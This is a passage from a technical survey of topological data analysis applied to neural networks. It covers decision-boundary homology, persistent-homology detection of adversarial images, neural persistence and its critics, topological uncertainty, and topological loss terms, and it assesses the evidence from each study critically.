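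They also proved that if no network of some architecture can match the Betti numbers of the positive class, every such network misclassifies some points, but the theorem sets no minimum on how many. A network that joins two discs with a very thin bridge has the wrong β0 but may still be almost perfectly accurate. The training experiment did not isolate the effect of topology, because 30 rings also have much more boundary to fit than one ring. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) gives two shapes with the same Betti numbers that seem to need different architectures.

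### Estimating a boundary from labeled samples

For real data, researchers have labeled points on either side of the boundary but usually none exactly on it. Computing the homology of each class separately does not solve the problem, because a hole in one class matters to the boundary only if the other class fills it. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, give an example in which one class has two pieces and two holes, the other has one piece and no hole, and the boundary is a single circle. Their method uses both classes together:

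1. Join two points of opposite classes if they lie within the threshold.
2. Join two points of the same class if they share a neighbor from the other class.
3. Fill in triangles and higher-dimensional simplices as in a Vietoris–Rips complex.
4. Raise the threshold and record the barcode.

At small thresholds, only points near the other class have edges, so the complex follows the boundary. A single distance threshold works poorly when the density of points varies. In a test with two circular boundaries of different sizes, no threshold showed both loops at once. A locally scaled version therefore joins opposite-class points xi and xj when

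‖xi − xj‖ ≤ κ√(ρiρj),

where ρi is the distance from xi to its k-th nearest point of the other class, and κ is the threshold that rises. On data with 25 circular boundaries of five sizes, this version found all 25 loops at similar values of κ, whereas the plain version found them in five batches.

Ramamurthy and colleagues proved that a related construction recovers the boundary's homology if the classes overlap only narrowly and there are enough samples. Images require many samples because the samples have to cover the boundary densely, and a boundary among 784-pixel images can have 783 dimensions. Each pair of MNIST digits has only about 2,000 test images. Ballester and colleagues also warn that these constructions may need very large samples.

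Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted to use the complexity of decision boundaries to match pretrained models to new data. They trained a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST, in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and in CIFAR-10, and measured complexity by adding up the Betti numbers β0 and β1 over all thresholds. The digits 0 and 4 had a complexity of 479. A model trained on 0 and 9 (525) classified 0s and 4s with 96.08% accuracy, while a model trained on 0 and 5 (1,058) reached only 63.41%. In all three collections, the five models closest in complexity to a data set did better on it, on average, than the five farthest from it.

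This evidence is weaker than it looks. A 4 resembles a 9 more than it resembles a 5, so comparing average images might have led to the same choice, but the experiment did not include that baseline. The description also does not say whether the experiment excluded the model trained on the same pair. Including that model would by itself raise the average of the closest five.

Ramamurthy and colleagues computed a model's complexity from the test images and the labels the model predicted for them, so two models that agree on those images get the same barcode, no matter how much their boundaries differ elsewhere. The appendix lists identical complexities for the MNIST data and the MNIST models. That may be a copying error, since the models make a few mistakes, but models with an average accuracy of 99.61% should produce values nearly identical to the data's anyway.

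Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, reduced the number of labels the method needs. Their algorithm links nearby unlabeled points in a graph and obtains labels for random points until it has two from opposite classes. It then obtains the label of the point halfway along the shortest path between them, and repeats this until it reaches an edge that crosses the boundary. On 2,000 artificial points with two circular boundaries, it recovered the full H1 diagram from half the labels.

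They also used the diagrams to choose among pretrained classifiers, picking the one whose H1 diagram was closest in bottleneck distance to that of the labeled data. The table gives the test errors of the neural networks they selected when 15% of the data was labeled. The ranges cover three ways of building the graph. For the last column, they averaged the predictions of the classifier chosen by its diagram with those of the classifier that made the fewest errors on the labeled points.

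| Data | Topology, random labels | Topology, active labels | Active labels, averaged with the validation choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (four features) | 43.2% | 10.6–43.2% | 0.4–1.3% |
| MNIST, 1 or 8 | 2.0% | 1.5–3.9% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, automobile or ship | 31.9% | 30.6–31.9% | 25.6–26.5% |

Active labeling helped in some cases, but using validation errors helped far more. The main results leave out the obvious baseline of choosing by validation error alone. It is hard to see what topology contributed, particularly on the Banknote data.

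### Are complicated boundaries easier to attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Guss and Salakhutdinov suggested, but did not test, that when a network can't produce the topology its data require, it compensates with a complicated geometry that makes it vulnerable to such examples. The vulnerability would then come from a boundary that is topologically too simple. One might instead expect a boundary with many pieces and holes to be easier to cross, because it would pass close to more inputs.

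Vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how far inputs are from the decision boundary, which Betti numbers don't measure. A straight-line boundary has no holes, but if it passes within 0.01 of every data point, tiny changes are enough to move inputs across it. Data that stay at least one unit away from a boundary made of 25 circles are much safer, even though that boundary has β1 = 25.

Barcodes contain distances. In the plain labeled complex, the first edge appears at the smallest distance between points of opposite classes. A barcode could therefore predict robustness even if robustness were unrelated to holes.

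Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured how far images lie from the decision boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the classification, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For an ordinarily trained network, even the change in the fiftieth direction was hard to see.

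Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from adversarial examples, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues did not compute Betti numbers, but a boundary this close in 50 independent directions makes a network vulnerable even if the boundary has no holes. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also takes a geometric approach, estimating how much of the input space lies near the boundary.

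There is little direct evidence that a decision boundary with complicated topology makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and research from 2025 and 2026 has added little. *Topo-ADV* (2026) calls work on topology and robustness "small but growing". It attacks classifiers of three-dimensional shapes by altering the persistent homology of the input, so it does not test the effect of the boundary's topology. In the experiments that Ballester and colleagues review, loss terms that simplify the boundary usually improved performance, but better performance does not imply resistance to attack. A good test would compare networks that have equal accuracy and equal distances from inputs to the boundary, but whose boundaries have different Betti numbers.

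### Traces of an attack in the activation graph

A separate claim is that adversarial inputs leave a recognizable trace inside the network, whatever the shape of its boundary. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, built a graph for each input. Its vertices are the input pixels and the neurons, and the edge from u to v has weight

φ(u, v) = |w_uv · h_u|,

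where h_u is the activation of u and w_uv is the weight of the connection. Edges enter from heaviest to lightest. Using H0, Gebhart and Schrater detected adversarial MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. However, the attack they describe tries to fool only the classifier. They themselves cite a review which found that earlier detectors often failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to predict an image's class from the edges in each persistent piece of the network's activation graph, weighted by the piece's lifetime. They trained it on unaltered images and tested it on 2,000 adversarial ones, all of which the network had misclassified. On MNIST, it recovered the original class for 70.3% of the images with a ReLU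 network and 83.4% with a sigmoid network. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 80.3% and 73.3%.

As a control, Gebhart and colleagues added random noise of the same size as each adversarial change, and the two kinds of change affected the graphs differently. Most adversarial images produced more edges in the persistent pieces than the originals did, but the added edges did not match those from ordinary images of the target class. They concluded that an attack disrupts the processing of the original image rather than imitating another class.

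They did not compare their classifier with one trained on the raw activations or on the pixels. An adversarial image is almost identical to the original, so a separate classifier trained on pixels would probably recover many of the original classes too, and the graph includes the pixels. The support vector machine's features are also not purely topological, because they include which edges belong to each piece, information that a barcode discards.

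Gebhart and colleagues ran a more limited test of barcodes without the edge identities. For most adversarial examples, the Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of the original and altered images rose almost linearly with the largest change to any pixel. A defender could not use this relationship directly, because computing the distance requires the original image.

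## Neural persistence as a measure of weight complexity, 2018 onward

The activation graph that Gebhart and Schrater built to detect adversarial images changes with every input, but a graph of the weights alone stays the same. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli et al., 2018) proposed a single number, computed from this weight graph, as a measure of a network's structural complexity. The measure's most practical use would be deciding when to stop training without a validation set. Later work found that in deep networks the number is nearly a proxy for the variance of the weights.

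### From a layer of weights to one number

The calculation has six steps:

1. Treat each layer as a two-sided graph, with the neurons that feed into it on one side, its own neurons on the other, and an edge for every weight.
2. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
3. Start with the neurons alone and add the edges from heaviest to lightest.
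4. Record the weight w of every edge that merges two separate pieces. All pieces exist from the start, at threshold 1, so each merge ends a bar of length 1 − w.
5. Combine the bar lengths with a p-norm: raise each to the power p, add them up, and take the p-th root.
6. Divide by the largest value possible for a layer of that size, then average over the layers.

The merging edges form the layer's heaviest spanning tree. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, therefore write the neural persistence of a layer as

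NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the weights in the tree. The extra 1 is for the piece that never merges, which counts as lasting until the threshold reaches 0.

With p = 2, a layer with two inputs, three outputs and the weights 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 can have different neural persistence values depending on how the weights are arranged.

| Arrangement | Weights from input 1 | Weights from input 2 | Weights in the tree | Neural persistence |
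|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | √1.86 ≈ 1.36 |
| B | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | √1.14 ≈ 1.07 |

In A, the three heaviest edges connect both inputs to the first two outputs. The fourth edge, with weight 0.7, only closes a cycle, and the third output stays separate until the threshold falls to 0.1. In B, the fourth edge connects the second input and completes the tree. The two layers have the same weights, and therefore the same variance, so the difference comes entirely from how the weights are arranged.

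Rieck and colleagues proved that for a layer with a total of V neurons on its two sides, neural persistence lies between 0 and (V − 1)^(1/p). The upper limit here is √4 = 2, and dividing by it gives normalized values of 0.68 for A and 0.53 for B. A second pair of bounds comes from replacing the weights in the tree with the heaviest or the lightest weights in the layer. For these six weights, the bounds are √1.14 and √2.75, and B's unnormalized value equals the lower one.

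The calculation is fast. Sorting n weights takes time proportional to n log n, and tracking the merges takes only slightly more than n steps. The result doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, the biases or the activation functions, and it doesn't change if all the weights double.

### Dropout, batch normalization and early stopping

Rieck and colleagues first checked whether neural persistence distinguishes trained networks from random ones. They compared 100 single-layer networks trained on MNIST with 100 whose training had diverged and with random matrices. The trained networks formed a separate group, while the diverged ones resembled random Gaussian matrices. Neural persistence also separated networks with about 91% accuracy from deliberately undertrained ones with 38% to 65%, which the clustering coefficient, a standard graph statistic, did not do.

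The next experiment tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values across each batch of examples. On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 650 neurons and 50 runs per setting, both techniques raised neural persistence and test accuracy, and dropout had the larger effect on each.

A network that trains for too long can fit peculiarities of its training data. The usual remedy is to set aside a validation set and stop when the loss on it no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when the average normalized neural persistence had not risen for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the data). On Fashion-MNIST, they simulated 625 combinations of this waiting time and an initial period without monitoring. On average, their rule stopped training 0.53 epochs earlier than the validation-loss rule, and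 accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower.

Results elsewhere varied more. On CIFAR-10, some settings gained almost 10 points of accuracy compared with stopping on validation loss, while others trained for up to 15 more epochs, out of a maximum of 80. On IMDB film reviews, most settings stopped earlier with little change in accuracy, but one lost 21 points. For convolutional layers, the rule never improved accuracy and lowered it by up to 4 points.

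The best argument for the rule comes from experiments with noisy labels. When Rieck and colleagues randomly permuted most of the training and validation labels, stopping on validation loss ended training late or not at all, and the networks overfitted. Stopping on neural persistence ended training at a more consistent point and gave better accuracy. With smaller training sets, it also did slightly better than stopping on validation loss, partly because the validation examples could be used for training. Stopping on training loss, which also needs no validation set, reached similar accuracy in less time except on the smallest data sets.

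A network with high neural persistence can still be inaccurate. Rieck and colleagues started some networks with a neural persistence of about 0.90 and others with about 0.38, and found no correlation between the final value and validation accuracy. Among networks that started high and ended between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 9.8% to 86.3%. This result does not rule out the stopping rule, which depends on the value leveling off, but many other quantities also level off as training settles.

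### Shuffled weights and weight variance

Rieck and colleagues tried a simpler statistic than neural persistence, the p-norm of all the weights. It never triggered the stopping rule, which they took as a sign that neural persistence captures information hidden in the full set of weights. Girrbach and colleagues tried another simple statistic, the variance of the scaled weights, and reached a different conclusion.

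Their argument starts from tighter bounds, which use only the heaviest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix, that is, each neuron's strongest connection. This connection is the first edge to reach the neuron, so it always merges two pieces and belongs to the tree. On 10,000 artificial matrices, the lower bound was off by 0.004 on average and the upper bound by 0.021. For arrangements A and B above, the upper bound is exact.

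Neural persistence is therefore high when many neurons have no connection nearly as strong as the heaviest one in the network. This can happen because most weights are small compared with the heaviest, which usually means a low variance after scaling. It can also happen because the heavy weights are concentrated in a few rows or columns, as in A, where the third output has only weak connections. Only the second case depends on how the weights are arranged.

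To test whether the arrangement of weights matters in practice, Girrbach and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each trained layer's matrix. This keeps every weight, and so the variance, but destroys the arrangement. In single-layer classifiers, neural persistence changed substantially, because the large weights had been concentrated on the most informative pixels. But in the later layers of deep networks, it usually changed by less than 0.02, about as much as it varies between random initializations.

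The deep networks had two to four layers of weights, and the team trained 20 of each design on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten letters and digits. A statistical test found a difference between the original and shuffled values in 60 of 72 comparisons for first layers, but in none of the 144 for later layers. With 20 networks per comparison, the test could miss small effects. Still, shuffling a trained layer would normally ruin the network's predictions, so a measure that hardly changes can't capture much of what the layer has learned.

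With no effect from the arrangement of the weights, neural persistence depends mainly on their variance. Among single-layer classifiers trained on the same data, a linear fit to the logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence. Separate fits for each deep architecture explained between 93% and nearly 100%. Part of this close fit probably comes from scaling, since both quantities are calculated after dividing the weights by the largest weight in the network. One unusually large weight therefore shrinks all the others, which lowers their variance and raises neural persistence. If this accounts for most of the relationship, neural persistence in these networks reflects how far the largest weight exceeds the rest, an even simpler property than variance.

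Variance also performed about as well as neural persistence in practical uses. Both statistics separated the networks with dropout and batch normalization on MNIST, but neither did on Fashion-MNIST, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the original result was specific to MNIST. The table gives their early-stopping results relative to validation error, averaged over many waiting times and initial periods. They propose deep graph persistence as a replacement for neural persistence.

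| Stopping rule | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural persistence | 0.91 epochs earlier, +0.19 points | 0.68 later, +0.03 | 1.76 later, +0.03 |
| Weight variance | 1.43 epochs later, +0.20 points | 1.99 later, +0.05 | 3.35 later, +0.03 |
| Deep graph persistence | 1.95 epochs earlier, +0.19 points | 0.71 later, +0.03 | 0.49 earlier, +0.03 |

The accuracy differences between the three rules are tiny, so variance can replace neural persistence at the cost of one to two extra epochs.

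Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after contacting Rieck's team and using its code. They suspect that the trained networks differed. One possible difference is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Girrbach and colleagues report using 0.003, which they describe as the original setting, but Rieck and colleagues list 0.0003 for the networks trained with the same optimizer. Either the experiments used different learning rates or one of the papers contains a typo.

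They also found that the normalization doesn't make layers of different sizes comparable. When they drew weights from the same distribution, larger matrices had lower normalized values. Each neuron in a larger matrix has more connections, so its strongest weight tends to be closer to the maximum.

### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, applied the layer-by-layer calculation to Gebhart and Schrater's activation graph, whose edges combine weights with activations, so that each input gets its own score. For each layer, they find the heaviest spanning tree and sort its N edge weights. The distance between two such sorted lists is

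d(w, w′) = √((1/N) Σ (wi − w′i)²).

To compute the topological uncertainty of a new input, the method takes the training examples that the network assigns to the same class and averages their persistence diagrams at each layer. The uncertainty is the distance from the input's diagram to this average, averaged over the layers. Replacing the class average with an empty diagram would give a quantity much like neural persistence.

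Topological uncertainty is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, for which networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Lacombe and colleagues compared it with the network's confidence in its prediction, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, topological uncertainty scored between 57% and 95% on six kinds of unfamiliar image, and confidence scored between 27% and 58%.

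The gap in AUC was even larger on molecular graphs. Topological uncertainty scored at least 99.8% in all four tests, while confidence scored between 1.1% and 1.7% in three of them. These low values mean that confidence separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so reversing the rule would turn an AUC of 1.7% into 98.3%. The final layer contained the information needed to separate the groups, although someone without examples of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't know to reverse the rule.

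Lacombe and colleagues also repeated the model-selection experiment of Ramamurthy and colleagues on pairs of MNIST digits. The five classifiers with the lowest topological uncertainty on new, unlabeled images were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. In a third test, as they flipped more pixels in MNIST images, accuracy fell and topological uncertainty rose, while confidence stayed close to 100%.

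Confidence is a weak baseline for a method that uses every layer. The sorted lists also discard which neurons the edges connect, so much of the score could come from the overall size of the activations. The obvious control, which needs no spanning tree, is to measure how far each layer's average activation is from its usual value.

### Deep graph persistence and shifted data

Deep graph persistence tries to correct two weaknesses of neural persistence, its dependence on variance and its treatment of each layer in isolation. Girrbach and colleagues first standardize the weights in each layer by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then take absolute values and divide by the largest value in the network, as before. A path through the network counts as only as strong as its weakest connection, and each pair of input a and output b gets the strength of its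 strongest path:

S(a, b) = max over paths from a to b of (the smallest weight on the path).

For example, if one path has weights 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the entry is 0.5. The last step is to compute neural persistence for S as though it were the weight matrix of a single layer. For MNIST, S has 784 rows and 10 columns however deep the network is.

The new measure did not vary systematically with weight variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear whether a network's weights alone are enough to judge how well it generalizes.

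It was more successful at detecting corrupted images. For this task, it multiplied the weights by the activations, as in topological uncertainty, and compared each image's tree with the average tree of every class. Statistical tests then checked whether a batch containing some corrupted images differed from a clean batch. The table gives the percentage of corrupted batches detected, with 100 images per batch. MAGDiff also uses activation-weighted connections but compares the whole final layer directly, without topology. The softmax baseline uses only the network's output probabilities.

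| Method | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, blur | Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | MNIST, Gaussian noise | MNIST, missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.9 | 11.8 | 43.1 | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| Topological uncertainty | 31.3 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 37.2 | 62.3 |
| MAGDiff | 38.5 | 17.8 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 66.0 |
| Deep graph persistence | 50.9 | 10.8 | 40.7 | 79.2 | 58.1 |

Deep graph persistence came first in eight of the 12 combinations of data set and corruption at this batch size. Its false alarm rate was about 2% or lower, so oversensitivity doesn't explain its detections. It was worse than the baselines at detecting rotated or zoomed images. MAGDiff beat topological uncertainty in nine of the 12 combinations, which suggests that the spanning tree often loses useful information about the activations.

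Girrbach and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. For Gaussian noise on MNIST, topological uncertainty detected 37.2% of the batches. Standardizing the layers raised this to 75.1%, following paths through the whole network without standardizing raised it to 67.7%, and doing both raised it to 79.2%. Standardizing, which is a simple rescaling, therefore achieves most of the improvement by itself, and following paths adds about four points.

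### Measuring overfitting and pruning weights

Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, analyzed loops as well as connected pieces. A graph that joins only neighboring layers has no triangles, so nothing can fill its loops. Watanabe and Yamana also linked neurons through longer paths, based on how relevant one neuron is to the other, and filled in every group of neurons that were all linked to one another. According to Ballester and colleagues, Watanabe and Yamana connected the resulting diagrams with a network's expressivity and the difficulty of its task.

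Watanabe and Yamana later used H1 to measure overfitting from the trained weights alone, which would help someone who downloads a network without its training data. They reasoned from a common explanation of dropout, that it prevents overfitting by keeping neurons from depending too much on one another. If so, loops among strongly linked neurons could be a sign of overfitting. They found that the measure indicated the degree of overfitting in convolutional networks trained on four image collections. The shuffling experiments of Girrbach and colleagues do not directly undermine this measure, because they concern H0 within single layers, but weight variance would be a natural baseline here too.

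Two other studies pursue the same goal. *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021) proposes using a network's homology to monitor its training. *Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis* (2023) treats the filters of a convolutional network as points in a space and tracks their topology as the weights change. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (2025) raises the basic objection that weight-only measures, including Rieck's and Watanabe's, leave out the data. The same weights can generalize well to one test set and badly to another, so no function of the weights alone can give the right generalization gap for both.

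Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. In iterative magnitude pruning, one trains the network, deletes the smallest weights, and repeats. Balwani and Krzyston (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Topological Insights into Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, tried to explain why this simple method works so well. Their idea is that it tends to keep the heaviest spanning tree and with it all the H0 information in the layer. A fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights, but its tree has only m + n − 1, so pruning can preserve the tree up to a compression ratio of

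mn / (m + n − 1).

For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs, the ratio of weights to tree edges is about 217 to 1. Balwani and Krzyston also proved a lower bound on the expected share of the tree found among the largest weights when a layer is pruned by this ratio. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the bound guarantees an average overlap of about 17%. The bound was not tight in their simulations, so the actual overlap can be larger.

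The explanation is also incomplete because the bound depends only on the size of the layer, so it is the same for trained and untrained weights. Shuffling the weights in the later layers of a deep network barely changes their neural persistence, so pruning can preserve this value without preserving what those layers have learned. Balwani and Krzyston also propose a modified algorithm that always keeps the tree, then keeps the largest remaining weights until it reaches the allowed number.

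*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested weight topology against a matched baseline, using a different construction. Each neuron's incoming weights form one point, and a Vietoris–Rips complex on these points gives both H0 and H1. Gogulapati trained 15 fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, three from each of five random starts: one with correct labels, one with a fixed random assignment of labels, and one with a new random assignment every epoch.

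When each neuron's weights were rescaled to length one, the third layer had higher total H1 persistence over training in the networks with correct labels than in either of the others, for all five starts. With only five starts, the smallest p-value the test could produce was 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Gogulapati then tried to identify the type of labels from the first five epochs. Accuracy was 60.0% with topological summaries, 66.7% with conventional measurements such as loss, weight norms and distances between neurons, and 60.0% with both. Guessing would give 33.3%. With 15 networks, the difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network. A classifier that recognized every network with correct labels and guessed between the two kinds of random labels would also average 66.7%.

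## Training networks with topological loss terms, 2018 onward

Apart from the fixed circle and Klein-bottle filters, the methods so far only measure a network. Researchers can also use a barcode to train one, by adding a term computed from it to the loss:

L = L_data + λ L_topo.

Here L_data is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the topological term. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026), a survey, divides topological terms into those that penalize a complicated barcode and those that impose a shape chosen in advance. These terms can clearly change how a network arranges its activations, but the evidence that they improve accuracy comes mainly from small labeled data sets. When the aim is to preserve the shape of the data, a penalty on ordinary distances does about as well.

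### How a barcode can be differentiated

Training requires a gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each learned number. Betti numbers are whole numbers, so they have no useful gradient. Births and deaths do, because in a Vietoris–Rips filtration each nonzero one equals the distance between one particular pair of points. If a death is d = ‖zi − zj‖, then

∂d/∂zi = (zi − zj)/d and ∂d/∂zj = −(zi − zj)/d,

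and the derivative with respect to every other point is zero. The chain rule then passes the gradient from these two points to the weights that produced them.

Suppose a network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The H0 deaths are 1 and 2, so a penalty that sums their squared deviations from 1 equals 0 + 1 = 1. Only the second death contributes to the gradient, which is 2 for the point at 3 and −2 for the point at 1. With a step size of 0.1, these two points move to 2.8 and 1.2, and the point at 0 stays where it is. The first gap is now 1.2, so the next step moves all three points. If training continues, they settle at 1/3, 4/3 and 7/3, with both gaps equal to 1.

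Tied distances make the gradient of an H0 loss ambiguous. At the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example, any two sides form a minimum spanning tree. The H0 deaths are the same whichever two the algorithm picks, but the gradient depends on the choice. In *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology*, Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues (2019) therefore assumed that all pairwise distances differ to prove that their H0 loss is differentiable. Exact ties almost never occur among continuously distributed points, and a tiny perturbation breaks any that do. Near-ties still matter because the tree can change between training steps, which abruptly switches the gradient to a different pair of points.

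The signal is also sparse. In a batch of 100 points, the spanning tree uses 99 of the 4,950 pairwise distances, and the other 98% don't affect the loss. An H1 bar depends on one distance for its birth and another for its death, so its gradient moves at most four points. The program also has to recompute the barcode for every batch, which takes a lot of computation when the barcode includes loops.

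### Removing pieces of a decision boundary

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, penalized unnecessary pieces of the boundary f(x) = 0. They defined the robustness of a piece c as the smallest change to f that would remove it, measured where the change is largest:

ρ(c) = min(|f(p)|, |f(q)|).

In the paper's example, the boundary includes a small loop. The lowest point inside it is p, where f = −0.55, and the lowest pass between the loop and the main boundary is q, where f = 0.21. Removing the loop by raising f to zero at p would require a change of 0.55. Lowering f to zero at q would merge the loop with the main boundary and require a change of only 0.21, so the loop's robustness is 0.21. The penalty is the sum of ρ(c)² over all pieces except the most robust one, and its gradient pushes f toward zero at whichever of the two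 points requires the smaller change.

There is no formula for p and q, so Chen and colleagues evaluated f on a 300 × 300 grid for two-dimensional data. For higher-dimensional data, they used a graph that joins each training point to its three nearest neighbors, which misses any piece of the boundary between training points.

They tested the penalty on kernel logistic regression, an older kind of classifier, not a deep network. The published averages exaggerate the benefit. On six artificial data sets, the published average error is 21.63% for the classifier with ordinary norm penalties and 16.92% for the topological version. But the six individual results for the ordinary classifier average 17.16%, so the real improvement is about 0.2 points. On six standard data sets, the individual results average 13.94% for the ordinary classifier and 12.64% for the topological version, and most of that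 difference comes from one set of 106 examples. The penalty did better on a kidney cancer data set with 243 examples, where it reduced the error from 31.38% to 26.81%.

Chen and colleagues also report a larger advantage on noisy data. When they perturbed 20% of the training labels, the topological version had an error rate of 19.4%, compared with over 30% for two methods that penalize the geometry of the boundary. However, the error rate was also 19.4% for a support vector machine and 19.5% for the ordinary classifier, so tolerating the noise did not require topology. Chen and colleagues define robustness in terms of changes to f, not to the inputs, and they did not test adversarial examples.

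### Controlling the spacing of activations

Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues worked with the latent codes of an autoencoder, the short vectors to which it compresses its inputs. For each batch, they added the loss

L_η = Σ |η − d|,

where the sum runs over the H0 deaths d. This pushes every edge of the spanning tree toward the chosen length η and so spaces the codes evenly.

They also proved that if every batch of b points from a set of m has no tree edge longer than β, then each point has at least m − b + 1 others within distance β. For batches of 100 from a set of 120, that is 21 neighbors. Training encourages this condition but does not guarantee it. Still, the result gives a reason to use η as the radius when counting neighbors.

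Hofer and colleagues applied their method to one-class learning, in which a system sees examples of a single class and must decide whether a new image belongs to it. They scored each image by counting the training examples whose latent codes lay within a distance η of its own. With 120 examples per class, this gave an AUC of 0.76 on CIFAR-10. The best competing method, which learns to recognize geometric transformations of the examples, scored 0.69 with 120 examples, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.85 with the full training set.

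This comparison gives the topological method an advantage, because its autoencoder had also trained on a large set of unlabeled images from CIFAR-100. An ordinary autoencoder with a standard one-class classifier scored 0.62, but it had a different architecture and scoring rule, so the connectivity loss may not explain the whole gap. Reducing the weight of that loss did lower the AUC, which suggests that it helps.

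Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020), in *Topologically Densified Distributions*, applied the same penalty to image classifiers with very few labeled examples. They divided each batch into groups of 16 images from the same class and computed H0 for each group from the activations just before the final linear classifier. The idea is that if random samples from a class are usually connected by short edges, new examples are likely to fall near the training examples. They are therefore likely to fall on the correct side of the decision boundary, provided the boundary is far enough from the training examples.

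The table gives test errors in percent. The rows without the topological penalty show the lowest test error over a grid of settings, which favors them. For the last row, the team chose the target length β using a validation set.

| Training | MNIST, 250 images | SVHN, 250 | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 29.5 |
| Variance penalty | 6.1 | 28.2 | 38.6 | 29.3 |
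| Variance penalty within classes | 6.2 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Same-class groups only | 7.1 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Same-class groups and H0 penalty | 5.9 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 28.8 |

This is the best evidence among these studies that a topological term can improve accuracy. Grouping the images by class explains part of the improvement on SVHN, but the penalty lowers the error by another 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the penalty's additional benefit falls from 1.5 points with 500 images to 0.1 with 1,000. The validation set was as large as the training set, which is a considerable drawback when labels are scarce.

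The reason for the improvement is less clear. The theory only requires the edges to be short, so penalizing edges longer than β should be enough. But Hofer and colleagues got better results by penalizing shorter edges as well, and they could not formally explain why. The variance penalties also didn't use the same-class groups, so a fairer test would give them those groups, or replace the spanning tree with each point's distance to its nearest neighbor.

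### Preserving the connectivity of the input

Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Topological Autoencoders*, wanted the latent codes to keep the connectivity of the input instead of a fixed spacing. For each batch, their method finds the minimum spanning tree T_X of the inputs and the tree T_Z of the latent codes. It then compares the lengths of the same edges in both spaces:

L_topo = ½ Σ over T_X of (d_X − d_Z)² + ½ Σ over T_Z of (d_Z − d_X)².

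Matching edges in this way gives more information than comparing two sorted lists of deaths, because the loss also depends on which inputs each edge connects. Both trees are necessary because they would share only about one edge at the start of training, and the shared edges alone would give almost no signal.

The loss can jump when a tree changes. Suppose inputs A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3, and their latent codes form a triangle with AB = 1 and both BC and AC very close to 2. If BC is slightly shorter than AC, both trees consist of AB and BC, and the loss is about 0. If AC is slightly shorter, the latent tree T_Z uses AC, which has length 3 in the input, and the loss jumps to about 0.5.

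The main test used ten 100-dimensional spheres inside a larger one, with two-dimensional latent codes. Moor and colleagues compared the topological autoencoder with PCA, an ordinary autoencoder, and the visualization methods t-SNE and UMAP. Only the topological autoencoder placed the ten clusters inside the outer sphere. It also preserved the density of the points best, although all the adjustable methods had been tuned for density. Its reconstruction error was 0.868, compared with 0.816 for the ordinary autoencoder.

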